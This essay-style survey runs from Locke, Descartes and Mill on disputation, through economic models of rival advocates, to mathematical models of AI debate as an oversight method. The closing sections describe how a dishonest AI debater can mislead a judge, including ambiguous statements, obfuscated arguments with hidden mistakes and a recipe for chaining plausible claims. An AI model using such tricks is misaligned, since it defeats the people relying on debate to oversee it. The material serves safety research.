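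But a distinction can also be the best result of a disputation, as Aquinas's distinction between lying and keeping quiet arguably was. Locke allowed for this by separating real differences in things from divisions that people make up. That seems right, but it does little to help a judge decide, in the middle of an argument, which kind a debater has just offered.

Locke also complained that disputation allowed nobody to give in. In *Some Thoughts Concerning Education* (1693), he advised parents not to let their sons learn formal disputing. In a perfect dispute, he says, "the opponent never takes any answer, nor the respondent ever yields to any argument", because anyone who did would look like a poor baffled wretch. He worried that students would take the habit into ordinary conversation. The *Essay* describes the schools as encouraging people to keep defending their chosen side "even after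 conviction", that is, after the argument had convinced them they were wrong.

Leibniz agreed with much of this description. He compared academic debate to leading someone into a dark room and hitting him from all directions, so that nobody could judge the blows. He thought the schools should have given the prize to whoever did best, not whoever spoke best, as they could in medicine. But he didn't think we could do without debate, because a council of war or a group of doctors at a bedside has to decide before anyone can see what will happen, with only arguments to go on. He wanted to reform debate instead. He said that if the parties had to respect rules with all their exceptions stated, they would need to debate pen in hand and keep minutes of what each side said.

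Minutes would help with some of Locke's complaints, because it is harder to change a word's meaning midway through a discussion when someone has written down how you first used it. They would help less with the drains example, because even a perfect record would not add the nine considerations that the discussion left out.

Locke thought it useful to consult others, even people less able than oneself, because everyone sees only part of a question. He thought that anyone who could not listen patiently to the case against his opinion showed that he held it out of prejudice. He objected to taking a side before examining the matter. Someone who wants to understand medicine should study diseases and their cures before joining one of the medical sects, because once he has joined he will start defending it without noticing.

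This seemingly sensible approach relies on people to look hard for flaws in a view when they have no particular reason to. Supporters of disputation have a point here, since assigning an opponent at least ensures that somebody is looking.

### What long advocacy does to a person

Descartes gave a reason for his doubts about advocates in his reply to the second set of objections to the *Meditations*, which Berquist quotes. He says that someone who prepares to attack a truth becomes less able to see it, because he turns his mind away from the reasons for it to look for reasons against it. This is a claim about attention, and the effect might wear off once the argument is over.

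Locke thought that arguing on any side, even against one's own opinion, does lasting damage because it gradually makes a person less able to tell truth from falsehood. "It is not safe to play with error", he says, or to dress it up as truth. It begins as sport, but the mind slowly loses its taste for truth. He warns that a man who often argues against what he thinks, to mislead others, is not far from believing himself. By then, truth and falsehood look so alike to him that he can let his interests choose between them without noticing.

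The young disputants Plato compares to puppies end up believing in nothing, rather than believing what they have argued for. Locke shared this worry, and thought that a student who concluded that there was only victory and no truth was worse off than one who merely enjoyed contradicting people. Disputing could conceivably produce both dogmatism and scepticism, perhaps in different people. But a critic who claims both should say when to expect each, or any result will seem to prove him right.

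One reply is that disputation exercises the mind. Aristotle recommended dialectical argument partly for this reason, and Berquist defends him. He argues that an untrained mind accepts any bad argument, just as a weak body catches any illness going round, so practice ought to make the mind harder to deceive. Another reply is that an advocate has to find out what the other side will say. John Stuart Mill noted in *On Liberty* (1859) that Cicero, the most famous lawyer in Rome, studied his opponent's case at least as hard as his own. Mill thought everyone should do the same, because "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."

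Cicero shows that an advocate can know both sides very well. But he studied his opponent's case to beat it, and someone can know every strong point on the other side yet treat each one only as an obstacle. Descartes's complaint was about weighing reasons, which a person can fail to do even when he knows them all.

### Mill's bystander

Mill conceded more than the other defenders of argument. He admitted that free discussion does not stop people from becoming sectarian and often makes them more so. They reject a truth more violently because they heard it from an opponent. He said the good effect is on "the calmer and more disinterested bystander", who can hear both sides.

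The partisans search energetically for arguments because they want to win, and the bystander weighs what they find. Mill thought that very few people could judge fairly between two sides when only one had an advocate, which is the position of the judge in what AI researchers call a consultancy. He concluded that truth has a chance only to the extent that every side of it has defenders who get a hearing. He worried less about violent conflict between parts of the truth than about half of it quietly disappearing.

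This concedes Descartes's point about advocates. Mill thought that some kinds of argument train the people who take part, but he did not expect impassioned partisans to benefit in this way. When partisans clash, he thought, the benefit goes to the audience. Descartes had mentioned that opposition might help other people understand his work, but he did not return to them when he criticised the schools. Mill has therefore changed the question, but usefully, since someone deciding whether to hold a debate may care much more about the listeners than about the speakers.

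His answer depends on there being a suitable bystander. The students who watched a disputation at a medieval university one week might have to take part in one the next. If Locke was right about what disputing does to people, they would have been poor judges. Plato's bystanders were annoyed with themselves for listening and got nothing from the quarrel. An enquirer like Descartes has to do much of the arguing himself, because he is working on questions that few others have thought about. He can't leave weighing the arguments to somebody in the audience who has only just heard of the problem.

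Mill said that a student should hear the arguments for a view from people who believe it and defend it in earnest, because a teacher's summary would be too weak. This is a problem for anyone who uses Mill to defend disputation or AI debate, where the parties often argue for sides they were given. But when an important truth has no real opponents, Mill wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a skilful devil's advocate could invent.

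Mill thought the medieval schools' disputations made students understand their own opinion and the opposing one, but had an incurable defect because they took their premises from authority. He ranked them well below Socrates's conversations, though he believed modern thought owed more to both than people liked to admit.

### Opponents with a shared task

Philosophers worried about their own profession have continued the argument. Janice Moulton's "A Paradigm of Philosophy: The Adversary Method" (1983) criticised the assumption that the best way to evaluate a philosophical claim is to expose it to the strongest possible opposition. She thought this encouraged philosophers to mistake aggression for ability, which particularly disadvantaged women because people admired aggression in men and disliked it in women. She also thought it led to bad reasoning, because philosophers concentrated on isolated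 claims that a single counterexample could refute and neglected whole systems of ideas. Bacon had made a similar point about carrying a candle into every corner.

Moulton's other objection was that an argument designed to persuade an opponent has to start from what the opponent accepts, which may not be what matters. Suppose Meera wants sixteen-year-olds to have the vote, and her opponent believes that only taxpayers should vote. She may win by showing that many sixteen-year-olds pay tax. But she thinks people should vote because they have to live under the laws, and nobody has discussed whether she is right. Aristotle and Berquist recommend starting from the other person's opinions to correct his mistake. That may well be the best way to correct a mistake, but it may still be a poor way to investigate a question neither person knows the answer to.

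Trudy Govier replied to critics like Moulton in *The Philosophy of Argument* (1999). She agreed that hostility and rudeness were bad and unnecessary, and called them ancillary adversariality. But she thought that a small amount of opposition was unavoidable, and she called this minimal adversariality. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If I hold a claim, I think that it is true.
2. I therefore think that its denial is false, and that people who accept the denial are mistaken.
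3. When I argue for the claim, I am arguing against what those people think.
4. On this question, then, they are my opponents.

The last step is doubtful. Phyllis Rooney (2010) objected that someone who disagrees with me need not be my opponent, even if one of us must be wrong. Two people who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals disagree, but they both want the right number and will probably add it up again. Govier could answer that by "opponent" she means only someone who disagrees with her in this way. Minimal adversariality would then be harmless, but it would give little support for setting up a contest with a winner and a loser.

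In *The Dialogical Roots of Deduction* (2020), Catarina Dutilh Novaes tries to explain how an exchange can be both adversarial and cooperative. She describes a mathematical proof as a dialogue between two characters, Prover and Skeptic. Skeptic grants some premises, and Prover tries to reach a conclusion from them in small steps. Skeptic checks each step, asks for an explanation if it isn't clear, and looks for a counterexample. They oppose each other at each step, but they share the aim of producing a correct proof that people can follow.

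Suppose Prover works out *n*² + *n* + 41 for *n* = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and gets 41, 43, 47 and 53, which are all prime. She continues to *n* = 39, finds a prime every time, and infers that the formula always gives a prime. Skeptic tries *n* = 40 and gets 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Prover has to give up her conclusion, but she still knows that the formula gives primes up to *n* = 39, and she has learned that forty successes in a row don't guarantee another.

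Descartes wanted disputants to weigh both sides. Skeptic doesn't do that here, and he doesn't need to, because anyone can multiply 41 by 41 and see that he is right. He also has to accept a step when it is sound. If he won a prize whenever Prover failed to finish, and the judge couldn't do arithmetic, he would have a reason to object to sound steps too, much like Locke's opponent who never takes an answer. Locke observed that mathematicians have little use for verbal distinctions, because they have settled what their words mean. The model is therefore most convincing for the kind of question that even the critics thought people could argue about safely. It is harder to say what Skeptic should do in the case of the market and its drains, where no single step settles the question.

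### What an experiment could settle

Experiments can't settle some of these disagreements, such as whether a probable answer is worth having when a certain one is unavailable, or whether a person who disagrees with you counts as an opponent. But many of the premises are predictions about what people will do, which most of these philosophers supported with little more than their own experience.

| Premise | A result that would count against it |
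| --- | --- |
| Hostile critics rarely find a flaw that the author has overlooked (Descartes). | Rivals find many mistakes in a text that its author missed after a careful search. |
| Practice as an advocate does not make someone a better judge (Descartes). | People whom researchers pick at random to practise advocacy judge new cases better than the rest. |
| Arguing against one's own opinion gradually weakens the ability to tell truth from falsehood (Locke). | After months of doing it, people judge unrelated questions as well as they did before. |
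| Young people who dispute a lot lose their beliefs (Plato). | They become more confident of what they already thought. |
| A disinterested bystander gains from hearing partisans clash (Mill). | Bystanders decide no better than they would have done without hearing the clash. |
| Advocates who believe their case are more useful to hear than people who don't (Mill). | Listeners learn just as much from advocates who drew their side by lot. |

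A fair test of Mill's claim would also compare debate with Locke's alternative, in which one person examines the whole question and reports on it without taking a side. Hearing two partisans might be much better than hearing one but still worse than hearing such a report.

The claims about how disputation affects the people who argue are the hardest to test properly. A researcher can ask a student to defend an assigned opinion for an afternoon and then check whether she has started to believe it. But Descartes was talking about people who had been advocates for a long time, and Locke thought the damage came gradually, so finding no harm after one afternoon wouldn't refute Locke's claim.

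## Economic models of rival advocates before a judge

Mill thought a bystander could learn from two partisans even if they learned nothing from each other. Economists have tried to work out when this is true, usually by assuming that each advocate wants to win and doesn't care about the truth. The judge in their models wants to decide correctly but relies on what the advocates choose to show.

### What silence gives away

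Sometimes the judge doesn't need a second advocate. Suppose a laboratory has graded a ladder from 1 to 5 for safety, and the manufacturer wants a buyer to believe that the grade is high. She can't forge the certificate, but she can withhold it. If the grade is 5, she will show it, so a buyer who sees no certificate can infer that the grade is 4 at most. A manufacturer with a 4 should then show hers too, or the buyer will suspect a lower grade. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then to a 2, so a buyer who sees no certificate can infer that the grade is 1.

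Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary when the decision-maker is shrewd and well informed. A ladder buyer, for example, has to know that a test certificate exists and what the manufacturer wants. If some manufacturers never had their ladders tested, one with a grade of 2 can stay silent, and the buyer may assume its ladder was never tested either.

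A naive judge believes the evidence he sees and doesn't consider what the parties may have withheld, so he needs parties with opposed interests to reach the right decision. Suppose both parties to a lawsuit know all the facts and can show them at no cost. The judge would award the plaintiff $60,000 if he knew everything. If he is about to award only $40,000, the plaintiff gains by showing him all the facts. If he is about to award $80,000, the defendant gains by showing them. Neither party can improve on an award of $60,000, so the judge settles on that amount without considering anyone's motives.

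This works only if the parties are opposed on the point that matters. Two builders competing for a school contract will expose each other's late deliveries, but neither will mention flammable cladding if both use it.

The naive judge is probably the more realistic of the two. Esponda and Vespa (2015), in *Endogenous sample selection and partial naiveté*, ran a laboratory experiment in which people saw information that was useful but biased because some facts were hidden. Anyone who understood the problem could easily have corrected for it, but essentially nobody corrected for it optimally. The law sometimes even requires naivety. Daughety and Reinganum (1998), in *On the Economics of Trials*, point out that when someone uses the privilege against self-incrimination, the court must not infer anything from their silence.

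### Paying someone to look

Milgrom and Roberts's result for the naive judge assumes that the parties already know the facts. Usually somebody has to find them, and a judge can't easily see how hard anyone has looked. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) offer a reason to hire two biased searchers instead of one neutral one.

Suppose a ministry is deciding whether to raise a fishing quota, cut it or leave it alone. There may be strong evidence for raising it and for cutting it. Searching for either kind takes a month and succeeds 60% of the time. If Ines, the ministry's only investigator, finds strong evidence on both sides, it cancels out and the quota stays the same. The quota also stays the same if she finds nothing or doesn't search.

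If the ministry can base her pay only on its decision, no combination of bonuses will make her search both sides. Suppose it pays her a bonus whenever the quota changes. Searching one side gives her a 60% chance of the bonus. Searching both lowers that chance to 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%, because she then gets the bonus only if exactly one search succeeds, so the second month of work makes her worse off. A bonus for leaving the quota alone doesn't help, because she can earn it by doing nothing.

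The ministry could instead pay Ines a bonus only if the quota goes up, and Tom a bonus only if it comes down. If Tom searches, Ines has a 24% chance of earning her bonus when she searches too, and no chance when she doesn't. A large enough bonus will therefore get her to search, and the same goes for Tom.

A single investigator is more practical when strong evidence is rare, but she still costs more than two advocates. If each search succeeds only 20% of the time, a second search raises Ines's chance of changing the quota from 20% to 32%. Her bonus has to be at least 8⅓ months' pay to make those 12 percentage points worth a month's work. Two advocates would each need a bonus of only 6¼ months' pay, and the ministry would pay a bonus equally often.

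The cost of using advocates is that they hide things. While looking for good news about the fish, Ines may come across a survey showing that the young ones are dying. On a fixed salary she would have no reason to keep this to herself. As an advocate she does, and the ministry learns about the survey only if Tom finds it as well. (Paying a lone investigator for changing the quota wouldn't keep her honest either. If she found strong evidence on both sides, she could earn her bonus by hiding half of it.)

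The choice of advocates may also matter. *Partisan Advocates* extends this model to contracts that pay for the information itself. In the extended model, partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. Mill also preferred advocates who believed their case, but his reason was that they would argue it better.

However, many decision-makers, such as regulators listening to lobbyists, can't pay people by results. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, study decision-makers who can't commit to such payments. They warn that intuition is a poor guide to how an opponent affects the incentive to search for information in this setting. An opponent might make a lobbyist work harder to keep up, or might convince her that her findings will make little difference.

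### A jury that counts

Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, model a jury that is naive and starts out prejudiced. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, explains their model as a coin-flipping experiment in which heads help the plaintiff and tails help the defendant. Each side pays for its own flips and reports only the ones that help its case. The jury treats the reported flips as a random sample.

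Suppose 70% of the available facts favour A, and each side examines 100 of them. A finds and reports 70 helpful facts, and B finds and reports 30. The jury sees 70 against 30 and correctly concludes that 70% of the facts favour A, even though both sides left out everything that hurt them.

Now suppose B can examine 300 facts and finds 90 that help. The jury sees 70 facts for A and 90 for B, all genuine, and concludes that only about 44% of the facts favour A. A judge who knew how many facts each side had examined could correct the mistake, since 70 out of 100 and 90 out of 300 both imply that A's share is 70%. But each side usually keeps that number to itself.

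The prejudice is easier to deal with, at least in some cases. A simplified version of the model shows why. Let *p* be the true share of facts favouring A. Let *X* be the number of facts A reports plus any head start the jury gives A, and let *Y* be the same for B. The jury's estimate of A's share is *X*/(*X* + *Y*). Let *V* be the amount at stake and *c* the cost of examining one fact. A has to examine 1/*p* facts on average to find a helpful one, so each helpful fact costs A *c*/*p*, and each one costs B *c*/(1 − *p*). Both keep searching until another helpful fact would be worth just what it costs:

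- for A, *VY*/(*X* + *Y*)² = *c*/*p*
- for B, *VX*/(*X* + *Y*)² = *c*/(1 − *p*)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives *X*/*Y* = *p*/(1 − *p*), so the jury's estimate equals *p*, whatever head start it gave either side.

For example, if the stake is worth 476 times the cost of examining a fact, each side examines 100 facts before an unprejudiced jury. If the jury instead starts as though it had already heard 20 facts for B, B reports only 10 more. A still reports 70, so the jury ends up at 70 against 30. The bias cancels out only if both sides find it worthwhile to produce evidence. With a head start of 50 facts, B produces nothing, A reports about 79 facts, and the jury ends up at 61% for A instead of 70%.

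Farmer and Pecorino (2000), in *Does jury bias matter?*, found that a different kind of prejudice generally does affect the outcome. Botelho describes it as multiplying the evidence instead of adding to it. Suppose the jury trusts B's lawyer so much that it counts each of B's facts twice. In the simplified model, both sides still examine equal numbers of facts, so they report facts in a ratio of 70 to 30. The jury counts this as 70 against 60 and puts A's share at 54%. B has no head start that would let it examine fewer facts, because the jury gives B extra credit only for facts that B produces.

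### How much money matters

The same equations give two possible reasons for B's 300 facts. B will examine three times as many facts as A if examining each one costs B a third of what it costs A, or if B has three times as much at stake.

Unequal costs do less damage in Daughety and Reinganum's model, where each side presents only its best piece of evidence and the court averages the two. Say an injury caused $100,000 of harm, and honest experts' estimates of it are spread evenly between $50,000 and $150,000. Each side consults experts one at a time until it finds an estimate that is good enough. If *d* is the true harm, *w* the width of the range, and *c*ₚ and *c*ᴅ what it costs the plaintiff and the defendant to consult one expert, then:

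- average award = *d* + ½(√(*wc*ᴅ) − √(*wc*ₚ))

If each expert costs either side $1,000, the plaintiff keeps hiring experts until one gives an estimate above $130,000, and the defendant until one gives an estimate below $70,000. The average award is $100,000, which is correct. If each expert costs the plaintiff $4,000 instead, she accepts any estimate above $110,000, and the average award falls to $95,000. Quadrupling her cost per expert reduces the award by 5%, whereas in the counting example, tripling A's cost per fact took A from 70% to 44%. The effect is smaller here because a tenth expert helps only if his estimate is more favorable than the first nine, while a jury that counts facts rewards every extra one. A rule that limits how much each side can present may therefore protect the poorer side.

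Bias can appear even when both sides face the same costs. Some courts first decide whether the defendant is liable and then set the award in a second stage. Suppose the second stage would produce an award of $100,000 and cost each side $10,000. A finding of liability then costs the defendant $110,000 but is worth only $90,000 to the plaintiff, so the defendant searches harder for evidence in the first stage. Daughety and Reinganum add that some people with good cases will foresee this and never sue.

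### When the judge investigates instead

Much of continental Europe uses an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge takes a large part in gathering evidence. This avoids paying two teams to search, and the judge has no side to favour. But Posner (1999), himself a judge, doubts in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* that the judge will search as hard as opposing lawyers do, because it is difficult to tell whether a judge has found the facts well. Experience can also make a judge search less. A judge who has seen many similar cases might start out thinking that the odds of guilt are 100 to 1. Evidence that is eight times as likely if the defendant is innocent would only lower the odds to 12.5 to 1, so she has little reason to look for it.

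Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, assumed that the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, which removes their most obvious advantage. The adversarial procedure was still strictly better. Shin attributes this to increasing returns, meaning that each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last.

For example, suppose a gallery and a family both claim a painting, each is equally likely to own it, and a document exists that proves which of them does. An arbitrator who investigates has a 60% chance of finding the document. If he doesn't find it, he tosses a coin, so he is right 80% of the time overall.

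Now the parties do the searching. The gallery has a professional archive and a 90% chance of finding the document, while the family has a 30% chance, for an average of 60%. Each side produces the document only if it helps. If neither does, the arbitrator reasons that the gallery would probably have found a document in its favour, so he rules for the family. He is right every time the family owns the painting and 90% of the time when the gallery does, or 95% overall. If both sides had a 60% chance, he would learn nothing from their silence, and his accuracy would fall back to 80%.

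So inequality helps this arbitrator, though it misled Froeb and Kobayashi's kind of jury, because he knows which side searches better and draws the right conclusion from its silence. If he tossed a coin whenever both sides were silent, he would be right only 80% of the time. If he mistakenly thought the family had the better archive and ruled for the gallery, he would be right only 65% of the time, which is worse than investigating alone.

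Other models are less favourable to advocates. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compared a court that relies on each side's most favourable evidence with one that averages a neutral sample, and found that neither is always better. This is plausible, because the extremes are a good guide to the middle of a range when the range has firm limits, but a bad one when there are occasional wild estimates. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that the adversarial procedure achieves any given level of justice at a lower social cost. They still thought the inquisitorial procedure might be preferable, because the state controls what it spends, while a defendant can spend only as much as their wealth allows.

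### Where the results stop holding

These results depend, to varying degrees, on four assumptions: the parties can't forge evidence, they have comparable resources, their interests are opposed, and the judge understands the evidence they present.

If forging a certificate costs nothing, every ladder will be certified as grade 5 and the buyer will learn nothing from the certificates. In practice forgery usually costs something, and advocates can still be informative if the side that is right can find favourable evidence at lower cost. Posner thinks this is generally so. He also argues that much of the effect of cross-examination is unseen, because lawyers don't call witnesses whose stories would fall apart under it.

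When resources are unequal, the court could try to subsidise the poorer side's searches or tax the richer side's. Daughety and Reinganum point out that the court would have to know how many searches each side had made, and that both sides would have reasons to misreport the number. The court could also gather some evidence itself, as American courts did when they appointed a scientific panel to examine the medical evidence on breast implants.

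Even opponents in a lawsuit share some interests. Suppose, as Posner does, that one side can raise its chance of winning by one percentage point by producing another piece of evidence, and the other side can cancel that gain at the same cost. Both save money by agreeing to leave the evidence out. This is sensible if the two pieces really do cancel, but the judge has to trust the parties that they do.

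These models depend most on the assumption that the judge understands the evidence. Suppose that 10 of every 100 facts favour A but look to the jury as though they favour B. B will report them along with the 30 that really help B, and A will leave them out. The jury then sees 60 facts for A against 40 for B, instead of 70 against 30. If both sides search twice as hard, the jury sees 120 against 80 and makes the same mistake with more confidence. Competition makes this worse because it gives B a reason to look for facts that the jury will misread. Computer scientists have tried to make the judge's task easier in models of AI debate by having the judge check only one small step of a long argument.

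## Mathematical models of AI debate

In their 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues reasoned that a liar has to defend every part of a false answer, while an opponent has to refute only one. They imagine two AI systems, Alice and Bob, advising someone on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska, and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The traveller can judge that last point without knowing much about either place.

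Each debater gives only the reply most damaging to the other side, rather than listing everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. A debater who changes her answer halfway, say to Hawaii, loses. The full case for Bali would be a huge tree of points, replies, and replies to replies, and the traveller sees only one path through it. That path is good evidence only if both debaters chose the best reply at every turn. Irving and colleagues compare the traveller to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can see who won, and so who is probably the better player, without being able to evaluate the moves.

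### A false total

Suppose a club's ledger has 1,024 entries that add up to £51,200. Clara tells a judge that the total is £51,300, and Dev says she is wrong. The judge has no time to add up the ledger, so they proceed as follows:

1. Dev asks Clara for the totals of the first 512 entries and the last 512. The true totals are £25,000 and £26,200. Her answers have to add up to £51,300, or the judge will see the contradiction, so at least one must be false. She says £25,000 and £26,300.
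2. Dev knows the true totals, so he pursues the second half and asks Clara to split it into two groups of 256.
3. They go on splitting, and Dev always pursues a group whose total is false. After the tenth split, Clara is left claiming that one particular entry is £160.
4. The judge looks up the entry, sees that it is £60, and rules for Dev.

If Clara had spread the extra £100 over both halves, Dev could have pursued either. If she had told the truth, he would have had no false total to pursue, and the judge would have ended up at an entry that matched her claim. The judge has checked ten small sums and read one entry. If Clara had instead handed over a full list with one false entry, a judge checking entries at random would have had to look at 512 of them for an even chance of finding it.

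Irving and colleagues use the same method to check a claim about how many primes there are below 2²⁰⁰. The debaters halve the range two hundred times, and the judge then tests whether the one remaining number is prime. The method also works for a long deterministic simulation. One debater says what state the system was in halfway through, and the other says which half contains the mistake.

Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for questions like Locke's about moving the market, where many considerations count. One debater summarises how the considerations add up, and the other challenges whichever part of the summary is wrong. This partly answers Locke's complaint that a disputation depends on a single argument, because that argument is now about one part of a full account. But Irving and colleagues are confident in this approach only when the considerations combine in a simple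 way, such as by addition. Considerations like the drains and the distance from the station may be hard to add because they may not be measured in the same units.

Clara loses partly because she has to commit to both totals before she knows which one Dev will pursue. Irving and colleagues found that commitment by the liar also helped the honest debater in a small experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs argued over which digit a picture showed, taking turns to reveal a total of six pixels to a third program, the judge, which could not see the rest of the picture. From six random pixels, the judge identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit at the start, but only 74.4% if it did not.

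### What perfect debaters could prove

A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Computer scientists roughly equate this with being practical. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time procedure and considered which questions it could settle with different amounts of help.

| What the judge gets | Class of problems | Example |
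| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | P | What does this ledger add up to? |
| One proposed answer | NP | Does this large sudoku have a solution? |
| An answer and one objection | Σ₂P | Is there a delivery plan that works whichever permitted set of roads is closed? |
| A debate whose number of turns can grow polynomially | PSPACE | Who wins this board game, which has a limit on turns, if both sides play perfectly? |

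PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof that debate reaches this class is short, because mathematicians already knew that any such problem can be rewritten as a question about a game. If *q* is the question and *H* is the judge's final check, the rewritten question has this form:

- ∃*x*₀ ∀*x*₁ ∃*x*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

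In words, the question is whether Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on, until the judge says yes. A debate is exactly this game. Alice can always win if she has such an opening statement, and otherwise Bob can.

The theorem assumes optimal play, meaning that each debater finds a winning statement whenever one exists, however much computing that takes. This is easy for Dev, who only has to add up a ledger. But a debater counting the primes below 2²⁰⁰ would need around 2¹⁰⁰ steps with the best method Irving and colleagues cite. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would take about 40,000 years. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake in the final check.

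Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect trained systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They take it to show that a weak judge need not limit what the debaters can be trained to do. They also worry that training might not settle on good play. Two debaters could both learn to be honest and then, with no lies to practise on, forget how to expose one. Either could then go back to lying and win for a while.

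### A mistake nobody can find

Two years later, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported what happened when people played the game on physics problems before human judges. The dishonest debaters used several tricks that Locke would have recognised, and the researchers found rules against some of them. One trick was to make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement. The opponent can question this copy later, which wouldn't be possible with the minutes Leibniz wanted. The copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer to suit.

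They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. Suppose two AI systems are asked whether a dam will survive a flood. Both have studied the records of thousands of dams and can tell that this one will fail. One of them argues that it will hold anyway:

1. It presents a thousand calculations, which together imply that the dam will hold. A judge could check any one of them.
2. One calculation is wrong. The system that wrote the argument doesn't know which, because it simply chose steps that looked plausible.
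3. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is false, so it knows that there is a mistake somewhere. But its knowledge comes from other dams, which is no help in finding a bad calculation about this one.
4. The judge asks which half of the argument contains the mistake. Dev could always answer this question about the ledger. Here the opponent has to guess, and its chance of guessing right at every split is about one in a thousand.
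5. The judge checks the calculation they arrive at and almost certainly finds nothing wrong with it.

If the judge accepts every argument in which the opponent fails to find a flaw, the dishonest system wins about 999 times out of a thousand. The judge could instead reject any long argument that the opponent insists is flawed somewhere. But if the dam is sound and an honest system presents a thousand correct calculations, a dishonest opponent can say that one of them must be wrong and that it can't tell which, and the judge will reject a correct argument.

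The judge hears the same debate whether or not the long argument contains a mistake. One side says the argument is reliable, the other says an argument this long probably has a mistake in it, and any calculation the judge checks is correct. It would therefore be unfair to punish the side that offered the argument, which may be sound, or the side that failed to find a flaw, since an honest debater may be unable to find one that exists.

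Barnes and Christiano give a simple recipe for arguments like this. A debater defending an answer picks a related claim that would be true if the answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and that the answer follows from it, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, ten claims chosen independently have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of all being true. In that case, the debater has probably been allowed to assume several falsehoods without knowing which they are, and it may be easy to "prove" the answer from them. The researchers thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were using, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string.

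Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, where finding the mistake is known to be extremely hard. The debate is over whether a 617-digit number has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a test that shows it does, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that there are no factors below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but anyone who could reliably say which could factor the number, and much of the encryption on the internet has depended on nobody being able to do that. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because the honest debater could explain to the judge why a failure to find the factors proves nothing. They expected this to be harder to explain when two arguments about icebergs look alike.

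The problem arises because experts can know things without being able to prove them to a layperson. A doctor may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis because she has seen many similar patients, but she may not be able to write an argument that justifies the same confidence in steps a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could use their expertise to find the weak point in such an argument without going through all of it. They concluded that this was too optimistic, and that a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters have enough computing power to check.

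### Making honesty affordable

The original theorem unrealistically allowed the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents a version in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps and wins even against a dishonest debater with exponentially more computing power. This version is "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their work in a reasonable time.

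Suppose a company asks an AI system how many of its 10,000 complaint letters are about late deliveries. Classifying a letter takes human judgement, but the company can't afford to have people read them all. One debater labels every letter and adds up the labels. The other looks for a letter with the wrong label and points to it, and a person reads only that letter. The honest debater does about as much work as it would to answer the question without a debate.

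The newer protocols also cover tasks that involve chance, which the 2018 version could not, provided that the final answer doesn't depend too heavily on small errors in the probabilities. Irving and colleagues had noticed that a dishonest debater simulating a random process could choose the outcome of each step to suit itself. For example, it could claim that each of a hundred coin tosses came up heads. No single toss would look suspicious, even though a hundred heads in a row essentially never happens.

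*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also restates the result in terms of rewards. If the debaters split a reward according to how likely the judge is to side with each, the debater arguing for the correct answer can expect to earn more while staying within the permitted computing time. This is a reason to hope that training the debaters against each other would favour honesty.

However, the honest debater still has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The system that recognised a failing dam, for example, would have to break its judgement down into simpler and simpler questions and follow only some of them, which brings back the problem of a mistake that nobody can find.

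In 2025 the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate, which Elasky and colleagues describe as an attempt to reduce the risk of persuasive arguments that are hard for a judge to evaluate. One debater, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. Its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. The main innovation is that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw in the prover's answer.

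In the dam example, the estimator can honestly give each of the thousand calculations a 99.9% chance of being right. If the mistakes are independent and the conclusion needs every calculation to be right, the chance that it holds is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the prover has not made its case. To win, the prover must show that one of the estimates is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the mistake is either.

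However, a dishonest estimator can give the same estimates when all thousand calculations are correct. The honest prover can truthfully say that each estimate is a tenth of a percentage point too low, but a judge who checks one calculation can hardly punish so small an error. The guarantee therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions would still hold if the estimates changed slightly. This excludes an argument that depends on every one of a thousand steps. An example of a stable argument is one that rests on nine independent pieces of evidence, any five of which would be enough. If each piece is 90% likely to be sound, the conclusion is 99.9% likely to hold, and lowering each estimate by a tenth of a point makes almost no difference.

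This is an improvement because a dishonest prover can no longer win merely by hiding its mistake. But an honest prover can still lose if its only argument is long and delicate, and long mathematical proofs are usually delicate. Stability alone is also not enough, according to Irving, because the prover must know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Without this requirement, he says, one could rewrite a problem algebraically so that there was always plenty of independent evidence. The rewritten argument would then count as stable even if the prover had no idea how to defend it.

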